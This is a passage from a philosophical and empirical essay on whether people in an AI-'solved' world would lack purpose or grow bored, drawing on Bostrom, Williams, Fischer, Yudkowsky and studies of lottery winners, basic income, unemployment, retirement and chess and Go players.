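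Sending a robot in Ben's place won't work, because Anna's pledge concerns Ben. Having a machine put him on the summit won't work either, if the pledge requires him to climb. But in a plastic world, editing Anna's brain so that she no longer minds would also keep her from being sad, and it would be much easier than climbing Everest. If Ben cares only about how Anna feels, his climb is unnecessary.

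He has a reason to climb only if he wants to give Anna what she wants, not just to remove her disappointment. Editing her would leave her original wish unfulfilled. Many people care about others in this way. A man who promised his dying mother that he would look after her garden wouldn't think he had kept his promise by making her forget she had asked.

A second difficulty concerns Anna's motive. Alexander suggests she would agree to the scheme because giving Ben a purpose lets her do some good too. But Ben's purpose is to prevent a sadness that Anna set up to give him that purpose, much as a woman might start fires so that her friend can be a firefighter. Ben's reason to act is real once the pledge exists, but both might reasonably feel that they could have skipped the scheme. Alexander calls the solution "a little gimmicky", and Bostrom says the bare version with two people is perhaps "a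 bit hokey".

More ordinary cases don't have this problem. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked their friend because they wanted to hear from him, and they would be disappointed to learn that he had put no thought into it. They didn't invent that wish to keep him busy. The same is true of handmade gifts and of traditions that require people to take part themselves. A family whose robots performed all its rituals would no longer be keeping up the tradition. Alexander adds that a robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur.

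These purposes seem real, but there may not be enough of them. A wedding speech takes a few evenings, while a job or a family can take up decades. Bostrom replies that there may be many "quiet values" that people overlook now because more urgent ones hide them, as the sun hides the stars. With no injustice left to fight, it would make sense to pay more attention to things like honouring one's ancestors or giving one's days a beautiful shape. This could be true, and people already pay more attention to such things when they aren't in a crisis. But nobody knows how many quiet values there are or whether they could fill a life.

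The last layer also depends on people continuing to want things from each other. If the couple would rather have an AI's speech, their friend has no reason to write one. Bostrom points out that AI companions may become very compelling, and that a generation raised with them might see preferring human company as a hang-up of older people.

### Sport, faith and places without utopia

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands what makes a great weightlifter, so anyone might turn out to have a hidden talent. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, a few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most closely. Missing one session, even for a mother's funeral, would put a competitor out of contention. Team games would be harder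 to predict, but the computer could give one side a 78.6 per cent chance of winning, with the rest depending on gusts of wind. Once people have engineered or robotic bodies, the richest player might buy the best one.

The objection is stronger for watching sport than for playing it. Spectators want suspense, but a runner who knows her finishing time in advance still has to run the race, and most people in a marathon already know that they won't win. People could choose not to look at the forecast. Bostrom suggests to Bi that ignorance might become a scarce good, worth saving for a special occasion like an old bottle of champagne. Unequal bodies may be easier to deal with, because organisers could give everyone identical bodies, as some sailing races use identical boats. Alexander worries that policing this would take something like a surveillance state, and that even defining an unfair advantage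 would be hard.

Alexander has a similar worry about religion. If people became intelligent enough to work out which religion is true, the answer might be none, and anyone who accepted that would lose their religious purposes. If one religion turned out to be true, going to church might become like paying taxes, a regular duty to a higher power that punishes neglect. He also asks how people could pray with no unmet needs, or repent of sins they could remove by editing their brains. His argument about finding the true religion assumes that intelligence can settle the question, which both believers and atheists may doubt. Even if it can, people could still honour their grandparents or keep a tradition without believing anything supernatural. But Alexander is right that ritual can't give everyone a purpose, because for many people its value depends on faith.

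Alexander's favorite idea in the book is Bostrom's brief, undeveloped suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who falls into a crevasse in such a zone can't call on machines for rescue, and if she dies, her death is permanent. Somebody would have to decide what happens if she changes her mind while dying. She might have agreed on a safe word beforehand, but some people might want zones without safe words, and others would have to decide whether to allow them. Alexander notes that wealth wouldn't settle political questions like these, so politics could also be a source of meaning.

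He goes further and suggests that bored utopians might farm like the Amish, knowing they would go hungry if the corn didn't grow, or live as Napoleon for a century with no memory of their former lives.

Such zones would restore danger, and hunger would give people inside a good reason to plant corn. But adults who chose to go in could have stayed outside and eaten, so their whole stay fits Suits's definition of a game. If that bothers them, they could have their memory of the choice erased, but then they would wrongly believe that their struggle was necessary, which would be much closer to Nozick's machine. Children born in a zone would never have agreed to live there, so their need would be real, but it would also be hard to justify leaving them hungry when the world outside could feed them.

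### How much would be lost

Bostrom's layers address much of the problem, but they don't restore the purpose that comes from having to do something useful. Alexander replies that most people don't have a very grand purpose of that kind now. If a meaningful life required a unique contribution that changed many other lives, few people today would have one. Most are "just sort of getting by", he writes, and they could do that in utopia while feeling wonderful.

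Alexander's reply works well against the demand for unique importance but less well against the more modest wish to be needed. A bus driver is replaceable, since someone else would take the job if she left. But somebody has to drive the bus, and her passengers depend on her while she does. In a post-instrumental world nobody has to drive, and her passengers might be slightly less safe if she insisted on doing it. Many ordinary people are also hard to replace at home, where a child or a sick parent needs them in particular. The reply shows that people can live good lives without being historically important, but it doesn't show that they can do so when nobody depends on them for anything.

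How bad it would be to lose practical purpose depends partly on what makes a life meaningful. Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work. This is more plausible if "work" covers any effort that achieves something worthwhile. It is hard to believe about paid work alone, because plenty of retired people and full-time parents seem to have meaningful lives.

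According to Hammerton's review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would not meet this requirement. But he asks why it wouldn't be enough for people to love and appreciate the good, which they would have better opportunities to do than anyone has now. He then offers his own theory, on which this can be enough for a meaningful life.

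Bostrom's question has some force. A doctor who cares about her patients would rather they were healthy than needed her, and it would be perverse of her to want people to fall ill to give her life more meaning. If people in a solved world are useless because everyone is well, then good people have got what they were working for. Still, the doctor might lose something when the last patient recovers, even if she is right to be glad about it.

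Bostrom also thinks the pleasure and beauty of such a life could make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these against each other, so nobody can tell whether they would compensate enough. He also wishes Bostrom had defended his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals. Both complaints are fair. A solved world may involve no loss of meaning if Bostrom is right, but if Metz is right, it involves a loss that better feelings can't repair, though ending disease and poverty may justify it.

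Both may also be too concerned with purpose. Bostrom mentions in passing that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to it, which would make the problem look smaller. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Bostrom asks what people very like himself would want. People in other times and places might have cared more about honour or having countless descendants, and Hanson expects future cultures to be at least as different from today's. The problem is still real for anyone who wants to be needed, but not everyone in a solved world would necessarily miss the same things.

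### Too much meaning before too little

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that for the foreseeable future people will have more meaning than they can cope with, because they will have to rebuild almost every institution around AI. He calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. Distributing electricity well in the United States took 40 years, he says, and although he expects AI to spread faster, he thinks people who expect it to take a year or two are badly wrong.

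Cowen says that AI has made him busier, because the reward for working harder has gone up, and that young people will have to learn it early or fall behind. He thinks there should be more leisure eventually, but he is 64 and doesn't expect to see it unless AI greatly extends his life. He imagines people working intensely for years and then stopping almost completely, though economists would normally expect them to spread their leisure out.

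He also expects being knowledgeable to count for less, and charisma and meeting face to face to count for more. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many personal appearances as before. Religion may become more varied, because anyone will be able to write their own sacred books with an AI's help. He guesses that about 2 per cent of people will do so.

Little of this conflicts with Bostrom's argument, because Cowen is describing an earlier period. He assumes that many jobs will still require humans and that institutions will change slowly. He allows that people might be playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future, which is roughly when Bostrom's problem begins. They disagree mainly about timing, since Bostrom thinks a solved world might follow fairly soon after machine intelligence. If Cowen is right, most adults alive today will be too busy to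 face Bostrom's problem.

The losses needn't all come at once, though. Someone can lose the practical reason to learn a skill, or find that a friend would rather confide in an AI, decades before machines run everything. People could suffer these losses during Cowen's hectic transition, even while they are overworked.

Cowen expects people to spend a lot of time debating where legitimate authority lies when AI knows more than governments do. AI may be better at that debate too, but he doesn't think people will let it take over. They would have a good reason not to, since a law that citizens make themselves can have an authority that a better law imposed on them would lack. Governing themselves could therefore remain a real purpose in a solved world, and a much larger one than giving a wedding speech, as long as people cared who made the decisions and still had the power to make them.

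## Whether very long and easy lives would become boring

Having a purpose doesn't stop people from getting bored. A night watchman has a good reason to stay at his post but can still find the work dull. Bostrom remarks in the Clearer Thinking interview that people with full fridges and free weekends already struggle with boredom because their lives are too easy. People in a solved world might live easy lives for thousands or even millions of years, and the worry is that they would eventually have done everything worth doing.

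A life can be boring because the person living it feels bored or because it keeps repeating itself. The feeling is an unpleasant restlessness that makes people want to do something else. Either can occur without the other. A teenager can be bored on safari, while a man with severe memory loss may enjoy solving the same crossword every morning. In a plastic world, people could edit out the feeling, but this would not make their lives less repetitive.

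Repetition may not be bad if nobody minds it. The forum post *God mode is boring* imagines the Pod, where 100,000 monks sit in the deepest meditative bliss forever and nothing else happens. Its author thinks monotony, more than a low level of happiness, is what repels people about some imagined futures. Many people would turn down a place in the Pod, but they may be judging it as a story, and a life can be dull to read about without being bad for the person living it. Bostrom points out in *Deep Utopia*, as quoted by steve.blog (2024), that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people living through them. Monotony is more clearly a loss for someone who wants new things to do and can't find any.

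### Williams's dilemma

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anyone who lived long enough would become bored. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. By Williams's count, she is 342 and stopped aging at 42. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Conditional desires are for things a person wants if they are going to be alive anyway, as someone who wants to die may still want painkillers in the meantime. Categorical desires give a person a reason to go on living, as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up might. Elina has run out of categorical desires because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her.

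Elina could escape boredom by changing her character and so finding new things worthwhile. Williams thought this would only replace one problem with another, because an endless life is worth wanting only if you would still be the person living it and it connects with what you care about now. After enough changes of character, it may be unclear whether Elina has survived, or why she should care, at 342, what happens to her successor.

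Changing character seems the better of the two options. People's tastes and ambitions change enormously between the ages of eight and eighty, but we don't conclude that the eight-year-old has died. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, doubt that remaining the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires. Someone who changes gradually can always have a reason to want to live another decade, even if she would feel nothing for the person she will be in a million years.

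The claim that a fixed character must run out of projects is also doubtful. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think it remarkably pessimistic to suppose that this would happen within 300 years. They quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who points out that some people find almost everything interesting and others are content with very little. The philosopher A. G. Gorman therefore defends the weaker conclusion that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

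That would be a strong reason to refuse an irreversible elixir, but a weaker reason to refuse another century of life, and Elina herself was able to stop taking hers. People in a solved world wouldn't have to commit to living forever as long as their society let them die when they chose. In a plastic world, they could also give themselves the features Gorman has in mind.

*Immortality and Meaning* (2009), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, concludes that neither side of this debate has firm grounds for its claims. This seems fair about endless life, which nobody has experienced. But a billion years is finite, and a supply of worthwhile things that would run out in an eternity might easily last that long.

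### Pleasures that come back

In his main reply to Williams, made in a 1994 paper, John Martin Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who makes a parachute jump to prove that she dares to has little reason to do it again, but people who have enjoyed good food, music or sex can still want them again. According to a summary by Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer adds that people have to space such pleasures out, because eating the same meal ten times a day would spoil it. But he sees no reason why well-spaced pleasures should ever run out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it.

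In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom similarly compares Shakespeare with tea. A few decades of study might permanently use up the interest a person can find in Shakespeare, but her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much to her as one she drank a century earlier. Tea never gives her the intense value of a profound discovery, but its value is renewable.

Repeatable pleasures seem to depend on appetites that recover. Thirst comes back within hours, and the pleasure of drinking comes back with it, but curiosity about who committed the murder in a detective novel doesn't come back once the reader knows. Forgetting would restore it, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a proposal that people in a very long life could "recycle" their desires because they would forget having satisfied them. Someone who read the same novel every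 thousand years might be gripped each time. Forgetting would prevent the feeling of boredom, but it wouldn't help a person who objects to the repetition itself.

Fischer imagines a comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week, and great sex once a month, forever. He agrees that this life lacks much of what people care about, and says only that the person would still have some reason to go on living. That is enough to answer Williams, who thought the reasons would run out, but it doesn't show that the life would be a very good one.

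Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also rely on projects and relationships. They argue that new diseases will keep appearing, so there will always be cures to find, and that people will keep writing novels faster than anyone can read them. They suspect their opponents of picturing life as a library with a fixed number of books, which a reader would eventually finish.

A solved world takes away some of these examples, because machines would find the cures and possibly write the novels. *Is Immortality Desirable?* mentions a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and it is hard to imagine her ever finishing. In Bostrom's world there might be nothing important left for her to discover, although she could spend a very long time learning what the machines had found.

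Friendship is much less likely to become boring. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that it would be odd to say you had had many friends and had got everything there was to get out of them. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher on Williams's side, imagines people saying this about mathematics and painting after a million years, when new works no longer seem new in any way that matters. He might be right about an art lover who mainly wants new insights. But people don't value friends mainly as a source of insights, so there is less in a friendship to use up.

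### Living without deadlines

People might also keep their projects but never get round to them, which Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call "motivation-boredom". They take the worry from Todd May and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people pursue things intensely partly because their time is limited. Someone who could always write a novel later would not have to start it today.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that the worry applies only to people who can't die at all. Someone immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident, such as driving off a cliff. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such a person would live 5,775 years on average, but the length of her own life would be uncertain enough to give her a reason not to put things off.

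This reply weakens as the risk of death falls. An average lifespan of 5,775 years implies about a 1 in 5,775 risk of death each year. An even chance of living a billion years would require an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 billion, which is about 250,000 times lower. Anyone that safe could put things off almost as freely as someone who couldn't die.

But people who cared about each other would still have reasons to do things now, however long they lived. A daughter is six for only one year, and a friend's wedding takes place on a particular day.

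### How much novelty a billion years would need

A billion years contains about 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, so a person who wanted a new experience every second would need that many different experiences. Giving each one its own label takes only 55 bits, or the answers to 55 yes-or-no questions, since 2^55 is about 3.6 × 10^16.

Experiences can easily be made different from one another, but it is hard to say which differences matter. For example, there are 2^64 ways to colour each of the 64 squares of a chessboard either black or white. A screen could show someone a different pattern every second for about 585 billion years, but she would be bored within an hour.

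The reviewer at steve.blog objects to Bostrom's whole idea of a solved world, arguing that ideas have no upper limit. Each new idea combines earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively. Even a thousand basic pursuits would give about 166 million different sets of three, and spending ten years on each set would take 1.7 billion years. But to someone who has already mastered chess, baking and fencing in other combinations, putting the three together may not feel like a new pursuit, so people might find far fewer combinations worth the time.

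Bostrom thinks that once people have had all the important ideas, each further year of life would be less interesting than the last, and that the decline would start quite quickly. Suppose the second year of a life is half as interesting as the first, the third year a third as interesting as the first, and so on. The total never stops growing, but a billion-year life would contain only about four times as much interest as a 100-year life.

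On the same assumption, more than half of the interest in a 100-year life would fall in the first ten years. Bostrom partly accepts this, joking that his lectures can't compete for interest with the toy xylophone his listeners got when they turned one. But few adults would say that their first ten years were more interesting than all the years since. Bostrom suggests that adults make up for slower progress by understanding things at a more sophisticated level. If he is right, counting what is new to a person misses much of what makes life interesting.

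### Yudkowsky's fun theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up these questions in a series of essays on what he called "fun theory" (2008–2009). In one of them, *Complex Novelty*, he argues that learning is fun but uses up the supply of things to learn, because nobody can have the same insight twice. People who generalise quickly use it up faster. A child enjoys noughts and crosses until she sees that careful play always ends in a draw. After that, she learns nothing new from another game, even if the moves are different.

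Yudkowsky's solution is for people to become more intelligent over time. A smarter mind gets through simple challenges sooner, but it can also understand things it couldn't before. Humans have much more to enjoy than chimpanzees do, and he thinks this gap is far larger than the difference in brain size. If people kept getting smarter, new kinds of fun might become available much faster than they could use them up.

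He also gives a mathematical reason to think that new insights never run out. Among all the computer programs of a given length that eventually stop, some program runs longest. No single method can find it for every length, so studying longer programs will keep requiring new ideas. This supports steve.blog's claim that discovery has no end, but it doesn't show that people would enjoy the later discoveries or that a mind of limited size could follow them.

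Yudkowsky warns in *Continuous Improvement* that if a good life requires exponentially growing resources, even a galaxy would support it for only a few thousand years. A mind that started with the mass of a human brain and grew by 2 per cent a year would outweigh the Sun after about 3,500 years and the whole Milky Way after about 4,900. To spread the same growth over a billion years, it could double only about once every seven million years. These figures are only an illustration, since better designs might get more thought out of each kilogram. But they suggest that anyone who lives for a billion years will probably spend most of that time hardly growing.

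### Life as a kaleidoscope

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom says that people who had reached such a plateau and couldn't develop any further needn't be stuck in a tedious rut. He says their life could be like a living kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns although its rules and limits stay fixed.

The comparison isn't wholly reassuring, since most people put a kaleidoscope down after a few minutes. Chess is a better example for Bostrom, because its rules and its 64 squares never change, yet some people happily study it all their lives. Moving one pawn can decide who wins, and it takes skill to see why. The number of possible positions can't be the only reason people keep studying chess, because the static on an old television has far more possible patterns. Nobody studies those, since changing one dot affects nothing that anyone cares about.

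A plateau would therefore be worth living on if the things that kept changing had consequences for the people there. Family life can be like this. An outsider might sum up a thousand years of it as meals, walks and conversations, but the family would care a great deal about who had fallen out with whom. A thousand years of slightly different sunsets seems much closer to the kaleidoscope on the shelf.

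Bostrom also suggests that people who run out of art could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to notice ever finer distinctions. Wine tasters already do something like this, and the differences they learn to notice are really in the wine. But the method has no obvious stopping point. With enough adjustment, a person could find television static as absorbing as *King Lear*, and she could then infer very little about what she was looking at from the fact that it interested her.

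Life could also stay rich for individuals even as history becomes less interesting. Bostrom expects what he calls objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay very high for perhaps a decade, and then gradually fall below the level of even the most stagnant periods in history, because people may by then have made the most important discoveries. This decline would matter a lot to someone who wanted to take part in great events, but it might not matter much to someone who mostly cared about her friends and her garden.

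### Whether to edit out boredom

If some people still got bored, a plastic world would let them remove their capacity for boredom. Bostrom suggests that people value interesting things because of an instinct to learn and explore, which helped their ancestors gain knowledge and skills. In a solved world, nobody's survival would depend on what they learned. The case for removing boredom is that people would no longer need it, and it would be cruel to make them endure it for a million years.

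Boredom is also useful because it pushes people towards something better for themselves. Someone who can't get bored might settle for the first tolerable pastime she finds. Yudkowsky discusses an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer lets software choose his passions at random. Peer is blissfully carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. He isn't suffering, and he could hardly be more motivated. Most people would think he could do better, but he would never realise this from how he feels.

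One answer is to replace the signal with something that doesn't hurt. Bostrom discusses a similar proposal for physical pain. People born unable to feel pain often have health problems because nothing warns them of injury. He imagines an "exoskin" of tiny sensors that would pull a hand away from a hot plate without causing pain. Similarly, an AI adviser could tell Peer that he had carved enough table legs and might like to try the cello, or an edit could make him curious about other things without making him tired of carving.

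Somebody would still have to decide when the signal should go off, and Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that this is harder than it looks. People want to get bored of playing the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour, but not of breathing. A mind built purely to get the highest score would try various activities, find the best one and repeat it almost forever, stopping occasionally to check for something better. Most people want variety for its own sake, and a painless signal designed only to maximise enjoyment would leave them without it.

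This is a good argument against deleting boredom, but not against reducing it. Someone who gets bored of her friends after an hour might reasonably want more patience, and someone who could stay absorbed in mathematics for a century might be glad of it. The danger is mostly in edits that remove any wish to reconsider. A person who deletes her boredom may never feel a need to get it back, whereas if she keeps it and regrets that, she can still delete it later. A sensible precaution would be to make such edits wear off after a set time, so that she is able to be bored again when she decides whether to repeat them.

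Nobody will face this choice soon. The steve.blog reviewer complains that Bostrom relies too heavily on brain editing, which will probably arrive long after machines can do people's work, because altering a brain safely is harder than building an AI of similar complexity. Extending life would also take time, since researchers might have to wait a century to see the side effects. The first people with nothing they need to do would then have ordinary brains and ordinary lifespans. They would have little reason to fear running out of novelty but would have to cope with boredom as people do now.

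## Evidence from people who need not work or whom machines outperform

Researchers can already study what happens when people with ordinary brains and lifespans get money without working, lose their jobs, or find that a machine outperforms them at something they care about. No study covers all three at once. Lottery winners have money but live among people with jobs, and the unemployed usually lose their income along with their work. Chess players have lost only the chance to be the best player, human or machine.

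### Winning the lottery

The common belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else owes a lot to a 1978 study that was too small to settle the question. The psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference in happiness, but with so few winners they could easily have missed a real difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, calculate that Brickman's result amounts to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) The average prize was about $1.18 million, so if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, Brickman's data fit anything from a loss of 0.4 standard deviations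 for the average winner to a gain of 0.7.

Lindqvist and his co-authors ran a much better study. They surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, and compared people who had the same chance of winning but, by luck, won different amounts. They published their analysis plan before seeing any survey data. An extra $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gain showed no sign of fading. The estimates for happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and too small to distinguish from zero.

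Winners seem to have judged their lives to be better mainly because their finances were better. When the researchers controlled for satisfaction with money, the effect of winning on overall life satisfaction shrank by 73 per cent. Winners may also have been a little more satisfied with their spare time, though this could have been chance.

These results are evidence against the idea that unearned wealth makes people miserable. They are much weaker evidence about life without work, because most winners of working age kept working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish winners cut their earnings immediately and permanently, but only modestly. Their model implies that a 20-year-old who wins $100,000 will earn about $17,000 less over the rest of her life, and a 60-year-old about $4,000 less.

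Few of the winners could have afforded to stop working. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to about $6,000 a year, while the median household in the survey had $47,000 a year to spend before the win. The players were about 60 on average when they answered the survey, and half skipped the question about satisfaction with work, probably because they had retired. So the study mostly compares older Swedes who have some extra money with those who have less.

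### A monthly income with no conditions

Trials of guaranteed income reach younger people. In the largest recent American trial, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes, and $50 a month to 2,000 others for comparison. Recipients were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, lists 58 per cent of the sample as employed and 57 per cent as parents.

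Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points and cut work by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut back by about as much. 24-hour diaries filled in on a phone app showed that most of the freed time went to leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start noticeably more of them.

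Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second year the gain was small and statistically insignificant, and by the end of the trial the estimates were slightly negative. Vivalt's team point out that a one-year study would have reached a very different conclusion. They also mention a companion paper, which found that recipients came to value work more and to think less of people who don't work. That would be surprising if recipients were learning to enjoy idleness.

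A German trial with a similar design had much better results. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, and researchers compared them with 1,580 others. Everyone was between 21 and 40, lived alone when the trial began, and had a below-average income. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the payments raised life satisfaction by 0.426 standard deviations, mental health by 0.306 and sense of purpose in life by 0.250. On an index combining all three, an average of 91 per cent of the gain remained in surveys 6 and 18 months after the payments stopped.

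The recipients slept longer, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and gave away 7 to 8 per cent of the money. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment, a small shift to part-time work that could be due to chance, and a small increase in people taking up education or training.

It isn't clear why the two trials differ so much. Bohmann's team suggest that the Germans had full control of the money because they lived alone, whereas the American payments went to households with three members on average. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and an average over 107 people is imprecise. The German trial alone is not enough to conclude that free money gives people purpose, but the two trials together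 are evidence against the fear that it takes purpose away.

The German trial's results count much less against the fear that people need work, because the recipients had both the money and their jobs. In WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a summary of the trial, co-leader Susann Fiedler says that even having the option to leave a job changes how people experience it. In a post-work world, people would also be free not to work, but most would have no job to experience differently. The trial's payments also lasted only three years. Someone who expects to need a career at 35 would be taking a risk by giving it up at 32, even if she wanted to.

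### Marienthal and the loss of work

Bohmann and her colleagues think staying in work probably helped their recipients feel better. They cite the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who argued that besides providing pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Jahoda had studied people who lost all of these at once.

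Marienthal was a small Austrian town that depended on one textile factory, which closed between July 1929 and February 1930. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there with a team of researchers in the winter of 1931–32. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes the material they collected, including records on 478 families, the life histories of 32 men and 30 women, time sheets for 80 people and lists of the meals eaten by 40 families.

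Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though unemployed people had all day to read, the library had stopped charging for loans, and it had just acquired the contents of another library. Even those who still borrowed took out fewer books, an average of 1.60 each instead of 3.23. This fits the main thesis of *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel 2017, first published in German in 1933) that long unemployment makes people apathetic, so that they stop using even the few opportunities they still have.

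Marienthal may not be a good preview of a world without work, because its people had also become very poor. The families in better spirits tended to have more money per head, and hunger and worry could explain the unread books just as well as idleness. The researchers did not compare Marienthal with a similar town whose factory was still open. According to Migrant Knowledge, many of them were also socialists committed to meaningful work, which may have affected what they noticed.

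Comparing the town's men and women does suggest that activity mattered. The women had lost factory wages too, but they still had households to run, and the researchers described them as unpaid rather than truly unemployed. Mainly the men lost their daily routine. This isn't conclusive, since losing a job may have been more humiliating for a man in 1931 than for a woman.

In 2020 a programme in Marienthal began to guarantee jobs to people who had been out of work for a long time. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, used random assignment within matched pairs and comparisons with other towns, and found that the jobs improved economic and non-economic well-being but not physical health.

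Some of the improvement came before the work started. In an earlier version of the paper, Kasy and Lehner (2022) reported that future participants already had higher well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in towns without the programme. Their jobs could not yet have been structuring their days, so at least part of what they had been missing must have been something that the promise of a job could restore, such as the prospect of an income or the respect of their neighbours.

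### Retirement as a test of lost activity

Retirement makes it easier to separate these losses, because retired people stop working but generally have a pension, and few people think less of them for not having a job.

*Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb 2014) used a long-running German household survey to follow people as they retired. Those who went straight from a job into retirement were about as satisfied with their lives as before, while people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied. Retiring may not change how an unemployed person spends the day, but the paper's explanation is that retirees no longer feel they are failing to do what society expects of them. They may also be relieved that nobody will make them apply for jobs.

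This is good news for a post-work society, because it suggests that much of the pain of unemployment comes from breaking a norm. If nobody worked, the norm would presumably disappear. A rich society could also replace the lost income, which would leave only the loss of whatever the work itself had provided.

On average, retirement does not seem to reduce people's sense of purpose and might even increase it. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans studied 8,113 older Americans. People who already feel aimless or ill may retire sooner, so simply comparing workers with retirees would be misleading. The researchers instead looked at changes in retirement caused by the ages at which people qualify for Social Security, the US state pension. They found that retiring increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among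 poorer people leaving jobs they disliked.

But averages can hide people who do badly. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore (2018), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent just after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security. They link this to men leaving work and changing how they live. Only some men retire at 62, so the increase among those who do may be considerably larger.

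Studies of pensioners also cannot show how a 20-year-old would manage if she had never been needed at work and never expected to be. A retired bus driver, by contrast, can look back on decades of getting people home, and most of her friends stopped work at about the same age.

### Meaning in rich and poor countries

The best-known evidence that wealth might make life less meaningful comes from comparing countries. *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), by the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, uses Gallup World Poll answers from 132 countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Rich countries also had higher suicide rates, and rates were lower in countries where more people reported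 meaning.

Oishi and Diener found that religion explained much of the difference. People in poorer countries were more religious, and religious people were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. If people in a rich country stayed religious, they might therefore keep their sense of meaning. A yes-or-no question is also a crude measure, since someone who is fairly sure that her life has meaning gives the same answer as someone who has never doubted it. People in different cultures may understand the question differently.

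Comparisons of individuals suggest the opposite. Sarah Ward and Laura King's *Poor but Happy?* (2016) found that Americans with higher incomes tended to report more meaning in their lives, although income made little difference to those already in good spirits. The German trial is even stronger evidence, because it chose recipients at random and found that the money increased their sense of purpose.

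These findings can all be true. Giving one person money leaves her church, her family and her neighbours' habits as they were. When a whole country grows rich over several generations, its people may stop going to church and stop relying on each other for help, and a three-year experiment couldn't detect either change. Oishi and Diener's result should therefore be a greater worry for people who expect abundance to change institutions than for people who simply distrust money. But their study compares countries at one time, so it can't show that any of them lost meaning by growing rich.

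### Chess and Go after the machines won

People still play chess even though machines outperform them, which suggests that the game's appeal does not depend on humans being the best at it. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. In December 2022, the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members.

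That figure includes people who signed up, played a few games and never came back. Pandemic lockdowns and *The Queen's Gambit*, a popular television drama about a chess prodigy, also contributed a lot to the growth. The growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers ruined chess, though it doesn't show that they made it more popular.

Machines seem to have improved how humans play Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions improved markedly after programs overtook them. They also played more moves that were new to the position,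 and these moves were better than earlier new moves had been. Professionals evidently learned from the machines and didn't merely memorise the openings the machines played most.

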